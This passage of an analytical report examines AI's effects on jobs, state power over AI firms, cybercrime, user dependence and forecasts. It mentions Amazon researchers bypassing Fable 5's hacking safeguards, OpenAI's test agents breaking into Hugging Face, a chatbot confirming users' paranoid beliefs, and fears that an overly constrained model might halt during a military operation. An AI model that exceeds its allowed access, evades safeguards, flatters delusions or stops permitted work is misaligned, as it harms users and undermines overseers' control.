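The Philippines seems to contradict this picture. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that outsourcing employment there is still growing, and that the industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025. Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, quotes the economist Torsten Slok, who thinks AI is "fueling its expansion". Both accounts can be true, because the decline began in rich countries, where companies may be closing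 call centres and sending the remaining work abroad. The Philippine figure also includes back-office and technical work.

The best evidence on junior software work comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between its peak in late 2022 and July 2025. Employment of older developers did not fall similarly. Across the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of the youngest workers fell by 13% relative to less exposed work, even after the economists controlled for firm-wide changes.

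Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, so a simple count of lost programming jobs would exaggerate AI's part. Comparing workers within the same firm removes only some of this problem, because a firm short of money may stop hiring graduates before it dismisses experienced staff. Lee (2026), in *New recruits and call centres are at risk*, reports a Goldman Sachs finding that job growth in industries exposed to AI has slowed since the second half of 2022, most clearly in Germany, Australia and the United States. ChatGPT appeared only in the last weeks of 2022, so some of the slowdown may have started before its release.

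### Who gets the savings

Experiments leave little doubt that AI can make workers more productive at particular tasks. Marciniak cites one in which 453 professionals did writing tasks 40% faster with ChatGPT and produced better work. In another study, an AI assistant helped 5,172 customer-support agents resolve 15% more issues per hour, and the least experienced agents gained most. This is encouraging for the abundance scenario, since a tool that most helps the least experienced workers could narrow pay gaps.

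But workers do not automatically receive what they save their employer. Marciniak also describes a study of freelancers, whose earnings and employment fell in occupations exposed to text and image generators, even if they had a good track record. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard examined Danish payrolls and found that workers using chatbots saved about 3% of their time on average, but received only 3% to 7% of that gain as higher pay. Their data end in 2024, before agents could do long tasks alone, so today's savings are probably larger, though it is less clear that workers now receive a larger share of them.

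National figures are harder to interpret. American output per hour grew at an annual rate of about 5% in the third quarter of 2025, more than twice its long-run average. One quarter is weak evidence, because productivity growth varies a lot from quarter to quarter. In the same quarter, the labour share in American business outside farming fell to 53.8%, the lowest since records began in 1947. It was about 64% around 2000, and most of the fall had happened by the early 2010s, before chatbots could do clerks' work. Economists have blamed the fall on trade, weaker unions, dominant firms and earlier kinds of automation.

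AI spending may be too small to have moved the labour share much yet. Businesses worldwide spend $177 billion on AI, around 0.15% of world output. Even in 2030, ordinary fluctuations could easily hide the small fall in the American labour share in Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario. The fall in their substantial scenario would be much easier to see.

Customers have done better than workers so far. When the price of a model falls by 90%, buyers save the difference immediately, without having to bargain. But the median firm in Ramp's data spends so little on AI that even a large price cut hardly helps it. Firms would save more by using AI for work they now pay people to do. If Ana's former employer saves $50,000 a year by using software, competition may eventually force it to cut its prices. Ana, who lost her whole salary, would then get back a small part of that saving as a customer.

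## Cases that test governments' power over AI firms

Disputes between governments and AI companies reveal more than market data about which side has power over the other. Several occurred in 2026 in the United States, where most of the leading companies are based. Predictions of corporate control would look stronger if companies could ignore officials, and the cyberpunk scenario would look stronger if nobody could enforce anything. A government victory counts against both, but it supports the concentrated control scenario only if no court, legislature or rival can overrule the officials who won.

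### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. It gave Mythos 5, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the best human experts, to a small group of organisations for defensive work. It put Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against hacking, on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way around those safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

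At 5:21 pm that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people.

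The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the flaw was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's case as described by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that Amazon's method made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that older models, including one of OpenAI's, could find them too. It also says that the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre examined Fable's original safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the flaws justified a worldwide shutdown, unless officials had evidence that they have not published.

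The legal basis was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export something. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. The Commerce Department had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein says it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter covered foreigners from every country, even though it cited a regulation about military intelligence in only a few, including China and Russia. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

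It is doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. A user sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model's parameters. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend those rules to remote access, which suggests that they did not already cover it. The government could respond that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this response is weak, because under the existing rules the mere possibility of obtaining a technology does not count as its release. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, which made the question much less urgent.

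### What users lost

The government first eased its controls on 26 June, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of approved American organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (Axios, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable became available again the next day.

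Most users could fall back on Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that the directive did not cover. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for any software that called Fable or Mythos, then disable it or send its requests elsewhere. The firm's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* expressed particular concern about tools that switch to the newest model automatically, since their owners might not know which model they were using.

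The British member of parliament Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). But they had only had it for three days, and few organisations can rebuild their work around a new model that quickly. The shutdown mostly took away an improvement, so it is weak evidence about what would happen to a hospital that lost an AI system it had relied on for years.

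Three American companies dominate the market for model APIs, so three letters like the one to Anthropic could cut off foreign customers, including hospitals, from nearly all of it. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, said in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026) that almost nobody had taken this possibility seriously and that Europe has no alternative ready. Many buyers may not want to pay for one. In a survey that Birchall cites, 43% of organisations said cost and performance mattered more to them than keeping AI under domestic control.

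European governments were already trying to reduce their exposure. On 3 June the European Commission had proposed tripling the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. A company that wanted protection sooner could download an open-weight model, which nobody could cut off by sending a letter, but it would be some months behind its American competitors.

Anthropic and its European customers depend on each other, since the company loses money when it turns them away. The Commerce Department, which decided on the directive, had much less to lose. Allies who fear another shutdown may buy elsewhere, which would hurt the United States, but those losses would build slowly and fall mostly on people outside the department.

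### Who prevailed in June

The government got most of what it wanted. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless programming requests. It promised to give officials early access to its most capable models, and staff and computing power to test them. In return, it got its models back and a chance to influence the rules for the whole industry. Bove notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which is difficult for a company whose products the government might switch off.

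By Sacks's account, Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to act but complied within hours when ordered to. That is strong evidence that the American state can still control a leading AI company when it uses legal force.

The result also came uncomfortably close to the concentrated control scenario. For 18 days a few officials decided who could use two of the world's most capable models, and by the end they were working from a list of approved organisations. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, testified that other departments had not reviewed the decision and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). He added that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not share new models voluntarily. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI received a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A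 French advisory body, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, thought the American government's approach had come to resemble China's.

This fell short of the full scenario because the officials controlled two models but not the market. Customers could use other models, Congress could question Kessler, and a company could sue.

Companies had been more successful a few weeks earlier, when the rule in question was still a draft. A draft executive order asked developers to give the government new models 90 days before release. President Trump delayed signing it after objections from the industry and from Sacks, PPC Land reports. The version he signed on 2 June asked for about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), and made the arrangement voluntary. The details stayed confidential, which makes it hard for voters to tell whether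 the government controls the companies or the companies control the government. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Trump asking him to publish the details.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The government had less power over Anthropic as a customer than as a regulator. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, and thought existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

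These restrictions existed only as written terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that Anthropic could neither see how the department used Claude nor stop it.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, shutting it out of military work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The court noticed that these threats contradict each other, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential. Anthropic refused. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

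On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for criticising it, and blocked both of the wider bans. On 25 September an appeals court, ruling under a different law, upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found it reasonable to fear that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. Neither ruling forces the department to use Claude. MeriTalk reports that by June the department was already about two thirds of the way through replacing Anthropic's systems.

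Neither side got what it most wanted. Hegseth did not get Claude on his terms, and Anthropic lost a customer and, by its own estimate, billions of dollars of business. Anthropic was not ruined, however. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that the company's November share sale valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion. The result does not clearly favour any of the three scenarios. A company refused the government, and a judge protected it from the harshest part of the punishment, which is roughly how divided power is supposed to work.

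But Hegseth also told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. If competitors are willing to take the contract, a supplier's refusal is a much weaker check on a government than an army's refusal. The case would have been a more revealing test if Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act, because a court might then have had to decide whether the government can force a company to provide AI for purposes the company considers unsafe.

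### Voluntary audits and a lawsuit

On 29 September Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind (Arnold & Porter, 2026, *What's In A Name?*). Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start a month before they have standards to apply.

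As of early December, it is too soon to know whether the companies will comply. The Accord is voluntary, so missing a deadline would not break the law, but Kessler's warning suggests that a company that drops out might receive a letter of its own. The Accord gives the administration some oversight without a vote in Congress, and it gives the companies a say in rules that might otherwise have been imposed on them. It looks like the mixture of corporate and state power that Bremmer described, and it could become either real supervision or a comfortable arrangement between insiders, depending largely on whether outsiders can read the audits.

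California is using its courts instead. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to *California sues OpenAI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), the state sued the company on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. The case is undecided, but a win for California would show that a state can hold an AI company responsible for its agents even while the federal government relies on promises.

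The suit came about four months after the break-in, whereas the export directive came three days after Fable's release. Courts are slower partly because the defendant gets to answer. The defendant's chance to answer is a good reason to prefer courts when a harm is limited and can be compensated, but a weak one when the harm is spreading by the hour.

### Losses from cybercrime

Crime figures offer better evidence of disorder than any of these disputes. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded losses of $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. Complaints that victims linked to AI accounted for about $893 million of the 2025 losses, a little over 4%. Even if AI had played no part in the 2022 losses, those complaints would explain only about a twelfth of the increase.

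The true share is probably higher, because someone who receives a fluent email or a call in a relative's cloned voice may never find out that a machine produced it. The totals also include only reported losses, so they can rise when more victims come forward. Investment fraud, much of it involving cryptocurrency, is the largest category, and it was growing before good chatbots existed.

These losses are serious for the victims, but they amount to less than 0.1% of American output. They show that police often cannot reach a fraudster in another country, but not that the state has lost its monopoly of force at home, since victims still report the crimes to the FBI. On this evidence, AI has so far added somewhat to a crime problem that was already getting worse.

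### What a loss of state authority would look like

The events of June show that governments can stop a leading AI company, and the dispute with Hegseth shows that companies do not always give in. But a few cases cannot show how often each side wins. Open conflicts make the news, while the public rarely hears about a company that quietly obeys a phone call or gets a rule weakened before it is published. Two of these cases also involve the same company and an administration that had quarrelled with it for months.

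All of these cases took place in the United States, and most other governments have much less power over these companies. None of the companies had automated police or soldiers to use against the government's. The cases therefore provide a good deal of evidence about American state power in 2026, but little about a future in which AI replaces the people who enforce orders.

Losing in court is not a sign of state weakness. When Judge Lin ruled against Hegseth, one part of the state restrained another. A real loss of authority would have looked more like this:

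| Case | What would have shown a loss of state authority |
|---|---|
| Export directive | Anthropic keeps serving foreign customers, and the government cannot make it stop |
| Defense Department dispute | The department cannot operate without Claude and has to accept whatever terms Anthropic sets |
| White House Accord | Companies turn inspectors away from their data centres, and police will not force the doors |
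| California suit | OpenAI loses, ignores the judgment, and no official can collect the money |
| Cybercrime | Businesses pay criminal groups for protection because the police no longer respond |

The case in the last row is the most likely to appear first, probably in a country whose police were already struggling, and it would also be the easiest to recognise. By contrast, a government that expects companies to disobey may stop giving them orders, and outsiders would find it hard to tell that government from one with no complaints.

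## Studies of dependence among AI users

Fable 5 had been available for only three days when the American government made Anthropic switch it off in June. Studies of longer use in classrooms, hospitals and private conversations give a better idea of how hard AI would be to give up.

Dependence on AI can mean several things. A person may have lost a skill, or never learned it, because a machine did the work. They may be emotionally attached to a chatbot, let it make their decisions, or be unable to change provider without losing something important. These kinds of dependence can occur separately. For example, a doctor may lose a skill because she uses a tool she dislikes, and a widower who loves a chatbot may still ignore its advice.

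| Kind of dependence | How it would show | Part of the definition it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | The person does worse without AI than before, or than people who never had it | Cannot supply the service oneself |
| Emotional attachment | Losing a particular chatbot causes distress | Cannot leave without serious loss |
| Deference in decisions | The person acts on the AI's judgement without using their own | None directly, though it gives the provider influence |
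| Inability to change provider | Another company's AI is no real substitute | Cannot replace the service |

The definition also requires that the provider not need the user in return. Studies of users can't test this, because it depends on the provider.

### Lost skill

The clearest experiment took place at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports that nearly 1,000 students practised mathematics either with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, with a version that gave hints and withheld answers, or without AI. The trial covered about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Afterwards the students took a test without AI.

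Students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on the test. Students with the hint-giving version solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* adds that students who used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less.

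This is strong evidence that easy answers can get in the way of learning, because the researchers assigned the tools at random. But it covers only a few lessons in one subject at one school, and the students had not yet learned the material, so the study could not test whether people lose skills they already have. The harm also depended on how the chatbot worked, so a company or school that cared about the problem could largely avoid it, as long as students did not open an ordinary chatbot in another window.

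Researchers have mostly used colonoscopy to study whether AI makes experts lose skills they already have. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that could become cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the video. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors perform worse without AI after they have used it. In that 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before four Polish centres introduced AI with 648 from the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors performed all of these procedures without AI. The share in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

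That would mean doctors found a growth in about 60 fewer people for every 1,000 patients. But the study was not randomised. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the season may have affected the result, and three months is a short time. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again.

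| Share of colonoscopies with a growth of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first phase to the last in either group. A lasting drop as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely, though the two studies counted different kinds of growth. But the experienced Norwegian doctors did no better with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The seven less experienced doctors did benefit, but three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, too few to say much about them individually.

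Pedersen and colleagues suggest an explanation that fits both studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did worse without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss may therefore come from a habit of looking less carefully, which fades once the tool is gone. That would be more reassuring for a hospital that planned to stop using AI than for one whose supplier cut it off overnight, because after a sudden cutoff the doctors would at first do worse, as the Polish doctors did.

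AI may even help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies on their own than doctors who had trained without it. But the study included only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

### Emotional attachment

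The longest randomised study of attachment to a general-purpose chatbot is probably *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks, and the participants sent more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned each person to type or speak to the chatbot, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

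The assigned conditions made only modest differences. People assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but tended to depend on the chatbot less. Voice chatbots seemed to help more than text ones at first, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Most strikingly, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

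That last result did not come from the randomised part of the study, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot. Every participant had a chatbot, so the study cannot show how they would have fared without one. Four weeks is also short for a relationship, and people who sign up for a study may differ from those who seek out an artificial partner.

Surveys give a better idea of how common such relationships are. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital questioned about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Nearly half of the Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship highly, but only 12% of the Poles did, and in most countries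 a middling rating was the most common. The 33% who had used AI as a companion therefore include many who don't think much of the relationship.

Those who used AI as a friend were also lonelier. The same figures could appear if AI companions had no effect on loneliness but lonely people were more likely to start using them. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 young people are lonely before any of them tries a chatbot, and that chatbots don't change how lonely anyone feels. Half of the lonely ones then get an AI companion, as do a quarter of the other 800. Of the 300 users, 100 (33%) are lonely, compared with 100 of the 700 non-users (14%). Users are therefore more than twice as likely to be lonely.

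A third factor could also cause both loneliness and heavy chatbot use. The survey found that young people without any of the friendships it asked about were especially likely to lack a trusted adult outside the family. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026) reports that well-being was more closely linked to safety at home, family finances and supportive relationships than to online habits. A teenager in an unhappy home might be lonely and also spend many evenings talking to a chatbot. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly give some people an AI companion and others none, preferably for much longer than four weeks. The Gallup researchers say their findings cannot settle the question.

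### Deference in decisions

In January 2026, Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain and colleagues published *Who's in Charge?*, the largest study so far of people handing their judgement to AI. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic at the time. Their co-authors Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

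Nobody read the conversations. One AI model discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, such as ordinary programming, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales:

- *Reality distortion* means that the conversation could give the user false beliefs. In a severe case, Claude confirms that the neighbours and the police are conspiring against someone.
- *Value judgement distortion* means that the user lets the AI decide what is right or who is good, for instance by asking for a verdict on a partner and accepting it.
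- *Action distortion* means that the user hands over important personal choices. Some people asked for every line of a romantic exchange and sent the messages word for word.

The ratings measure the potential for harm, because a conversation rarely reveals what someone truly values or does afterwards. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a fairly easy test on a four-level scale, since a model that always answered "mild" would fail only on the severe cases. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing topics than for counting cases precisely.

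Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each occurred at a rate between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health, but less than 1% of those about software. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still produce 76,000 cases of severe reality distortion daily.

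Those are shares of conversations, and the share of people affected could be very different. If severe cases occurred at random, someone who had five conversations a day would have one roughly every nine months. But they probably cluster among people already in trouble, so most users might never have one while a few have them every week. The study analyzed each conversation separately, so it cannot show whether this happens.

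In 0.048% of conversations there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% that the user had acted on what they read in a way that did not reflect their values. People who had sent messages that Claude wrote sometimes came back to say "it wasn't me". Both percentages are probably too low, since most people who regret a message don't return to the chatbot to say so.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of positive ratings than average. Conversations in which users showed regret scored lower, but those in which users had come to believe something false still scored above average. A company that trained its AI simply to please people might therefore make it more likely to agree with their delusions. This effect may be weaker in practice. Sharma and colleagues tested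 a model that Anthropic-style training uses to predict which answers people prefer, and found that choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change the rate of harmful ones.

Problematic conversations also became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. This could be because users came to trust AI more, or because the mix of users leaving ratings changed. The study covers only Claude, and other companies' chatbots and customers may behave quite differently.

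Sharma and colleagues don't consider deference to an AI bad in itself. They compare it with following a doctor's advice, and they don't think a sailor with satellite navigation has lost any power if she forgets how to steer by the stars. They worry about people who end up with false beliefs or act against their own values. A person could defer to an AI constantly without either happening, as long as its advice was good and served their interests.

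### Changing provider

No study of comparable quality has measured how much people lose when they change provider. Ramp's data showed that businesses often pay for more than one AI, but a company can send its software's requests to another provider more easily than a person can replace an AI they confide in. The best evidence comes from cases in which people lost access to a model or a company's service.

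In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model that many people found unusually warm, with GPT-5. Many users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI gave in when many customers complained at once, but the smaller group still attached to the model could not keep it.

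The Claude study found similar distress about losing access. Some users worried about message limits or losing a conversation. Others, who described Claude as a romantic partner, kept "memory files" with names, anniversaries and shared history to continue the relationship in a new conversation. These files also make it easier to switch to another company's chatbot, since a user can paste them in, though the new chatbot may not sound like the same partner.

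Ordinary assistants create a more practical problem as they store more about their users. Suppose Ana, the payroll clerk, has used one for five years. It remembers her child's allergies and every letter from her landlord, and it can log in to her bank and her clinic. She can take some of this with her. European law, for example, gives people the right to a copy of the data they have supplied. But a new assistant also needs permission from the bank and the clinic to use her accounts. If they accept only one company's agent, even a full copy of her records will not help her much. Her dependence then has little to do with her own habits and results from an arrangement between large organisations.

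### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI let people create chatbots with invented personalities and talk to them as friends, therapists or lovers. Investors once valued it at more than $1 billion, but it lost money and faced lawsuits over the deaths of young users. It settled the lawsuits in early 2026 and filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, which left it unclear what would happen to users' conversations.

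Harrison Dupré (2026), in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*, puts the number of Character.AI users at about 21 million, at least 2.1 million of them minors. The data for sale include locations, risk scores and chat logs, which are often sexual or deeply personal. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, describes a test in which a chatbot posing as a therapist told the tester that anything shared would stay "just between you and me". The company's written assurances are also in dispute. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports the states' view that the company had promised never to sell the data. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports the company's view that its privacy policy already allowed a transfer.

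The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs, had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge insisted on a name. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, found that the contract would transfer the chats without asking users again and that the privacy promises covering them would end when the sale closed. Forty-two state attorneys general opposed the sale.

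Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says the buyer will keep the service running, adults will keep their characters and chat histories, and no accounts or data of users under 18 will be transferred. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. If it approves, the buyer will pay about $1.70 per adult account, a price that also covers the brand and the AI models.

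Users could stop using the service, but they could not take their characters to a competitor or choose a trusted buyer for their conversations. Their attachment did not give Character.AI much power either, since the company still went bankrupt. People outside the company could also intervene. A judge made the bidder name its backer, and the terms of the sale now exclude minors' data. In a concentrated control scenario, users would have no such officials to turn to.

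### How reliance could become subordination

None of these studies shows that AI companies rule their users. Reliance becomes subordination only if someone can use it to make people do or accept things they otherwise would not. Political philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, say that a person is dominated when someone else can interfere in their choices at will, even if they never do. This idea is close to this report's definition of control. Applying it requires looking at what the provider may do, whereas most of the research is about how users feel and perform.

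Each kind of dependence could give a provider power in a different way. Losing skills weakens workers as a group. If doctors could no longer find growths without AI, the supplier could raise its price, and a hospital might fear a dispute with the supplier more than a strike by its doctors. Attachment to an AI lets a company charge for something that feels irreplaceable or change its character without warning. For most people the result would be a bad bargain, well short of political subordination.

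Deference seems more dangerous politically because it can affect people who are free to stop using the AI. If a company slightly tilted the advice that its AI gave to 100 million people before an election, few would see a reason to switch, because the answers would still look helpful. Sharma and colleagues describe a slower process that nobody has to plan, in which teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone even if the AI's suggestions gradually pulled the teams' work away from what their members valued. Their study shows that some users accept an AI's verdicts with little resistance, which both scenarios require, but it does not show that either has happened.

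Other kinds of dependence become a threat when users can't change provider. The company can then set conditions for keeping an account, such as staying away from protests. The danger grows with the number of things one account controls, because a user in a dispute over any of them can lose all the rest.

### Electricity and doctors

On one view, dependence on AI is another case of the division of labour, which has made people richer and mostly freer. People already rely on power companies and surgeons for things they could not do themselves, yet neither group rules over them. If this view is right, economists' estimates of what users would have to be paid to give up AI would measure how useful it is, but not who holds power.

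This is a good reply to anyone who treats heavy use as a form of servitude. But people can safely rely on electricity and doctors because of particular rules and alternatives, and AI has only some of these.

| Protection | Electricity | Doctors | AI assistants in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people go elsewhere? | Often not, so regulators limit prices | Usually, and they can get their records | Mostly yes, but with some loss of memory and familiarity |
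| Can the provider refuse a customer? | Only on set grounds, usually after notice | Often, but rarely in an emergency | Usually, under its own terms |
| Who checks the advice? | There is none to check | Other doctors, professional bodies and courts | Mainly the company, with some outside testing |
| Does it reach into other parts of life? | Yes, but power companies don't decide how people use it | Mostly limited to health | Potentially all of them |

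A person doesn't need every protection. A monopoly may be tolerable if it must serve everybody on the same terms, as an electricity network usually must. A provider that may refuse customers may be tolerable if there are a dozen others. This argument fails when a provider has neither competitors nor a duty to serve everybody on the same terms, because people then cannot leave and nobody can overrule it. The argument is also weaker for a service that gives advice, because advice, unlike electricity, can influence how people vote.

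Doctors are the closer comparison, and their history is less comforting than the reply implies. In a 1961 survey at a Chicago hospital, about 90% of doctors preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. In a survey at a hospital in Rochester, New York, in the late 1970s, 97% preferred to tell them. Patients relied on doctors just as much in 1961, but doctors then felt entitled to decide what patients should know. Medical ethics, lawsuits and patients' demands changed the relationship without making anyone less dependent on medicine.

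Electricity customers also had to obtain their protections. New York and Wisconsin set up commissions to regulate power companies in 1907, 25 years after Thomas Edison opened a power station in Manhattan. ChatGPT is four years old, so AI users are not obviously late in obtaining theirs. But the electricity customers of 1907 included voters whose work the economy needed, and this may not stay true of AI users.

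## Forecasts, expert surveys and scenario exercises

For now, forecasters can only estimate whether AI users will keep the economic importance that electricity customers had in 1907, and most estimate something narrower. The large expert surveys of 2025 and 2026 covered growth, wealth, crime or democracy separately. None of the surveys described here had respondents choose between concentrated control, cyberpunk disorder and shared abundance.

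### Questions about whole societies

Two websites have come closest, using the five worlds that Aaronson and Barak described. Metaculus collects probability estimates from volunteers, and Manifold lets people bet play money. The table compares a snapshot of Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), taken when it had 230 forecasters, with one of Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*

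| World | Metaculus | Manifold |
|---|---|---|
| Futurama (AI does more good than harm) | 27.1% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia (AI does great harm, but civilisation continues) | 24.7% | 9% |
| Singularia (benevolent AIs run things) | 20% | 38% |
| Paperclipalypse (AI wipes out humanity) | 16.5% | 7% |
| AI-Fizzle (AI stalls) | 11.8% | 10% |

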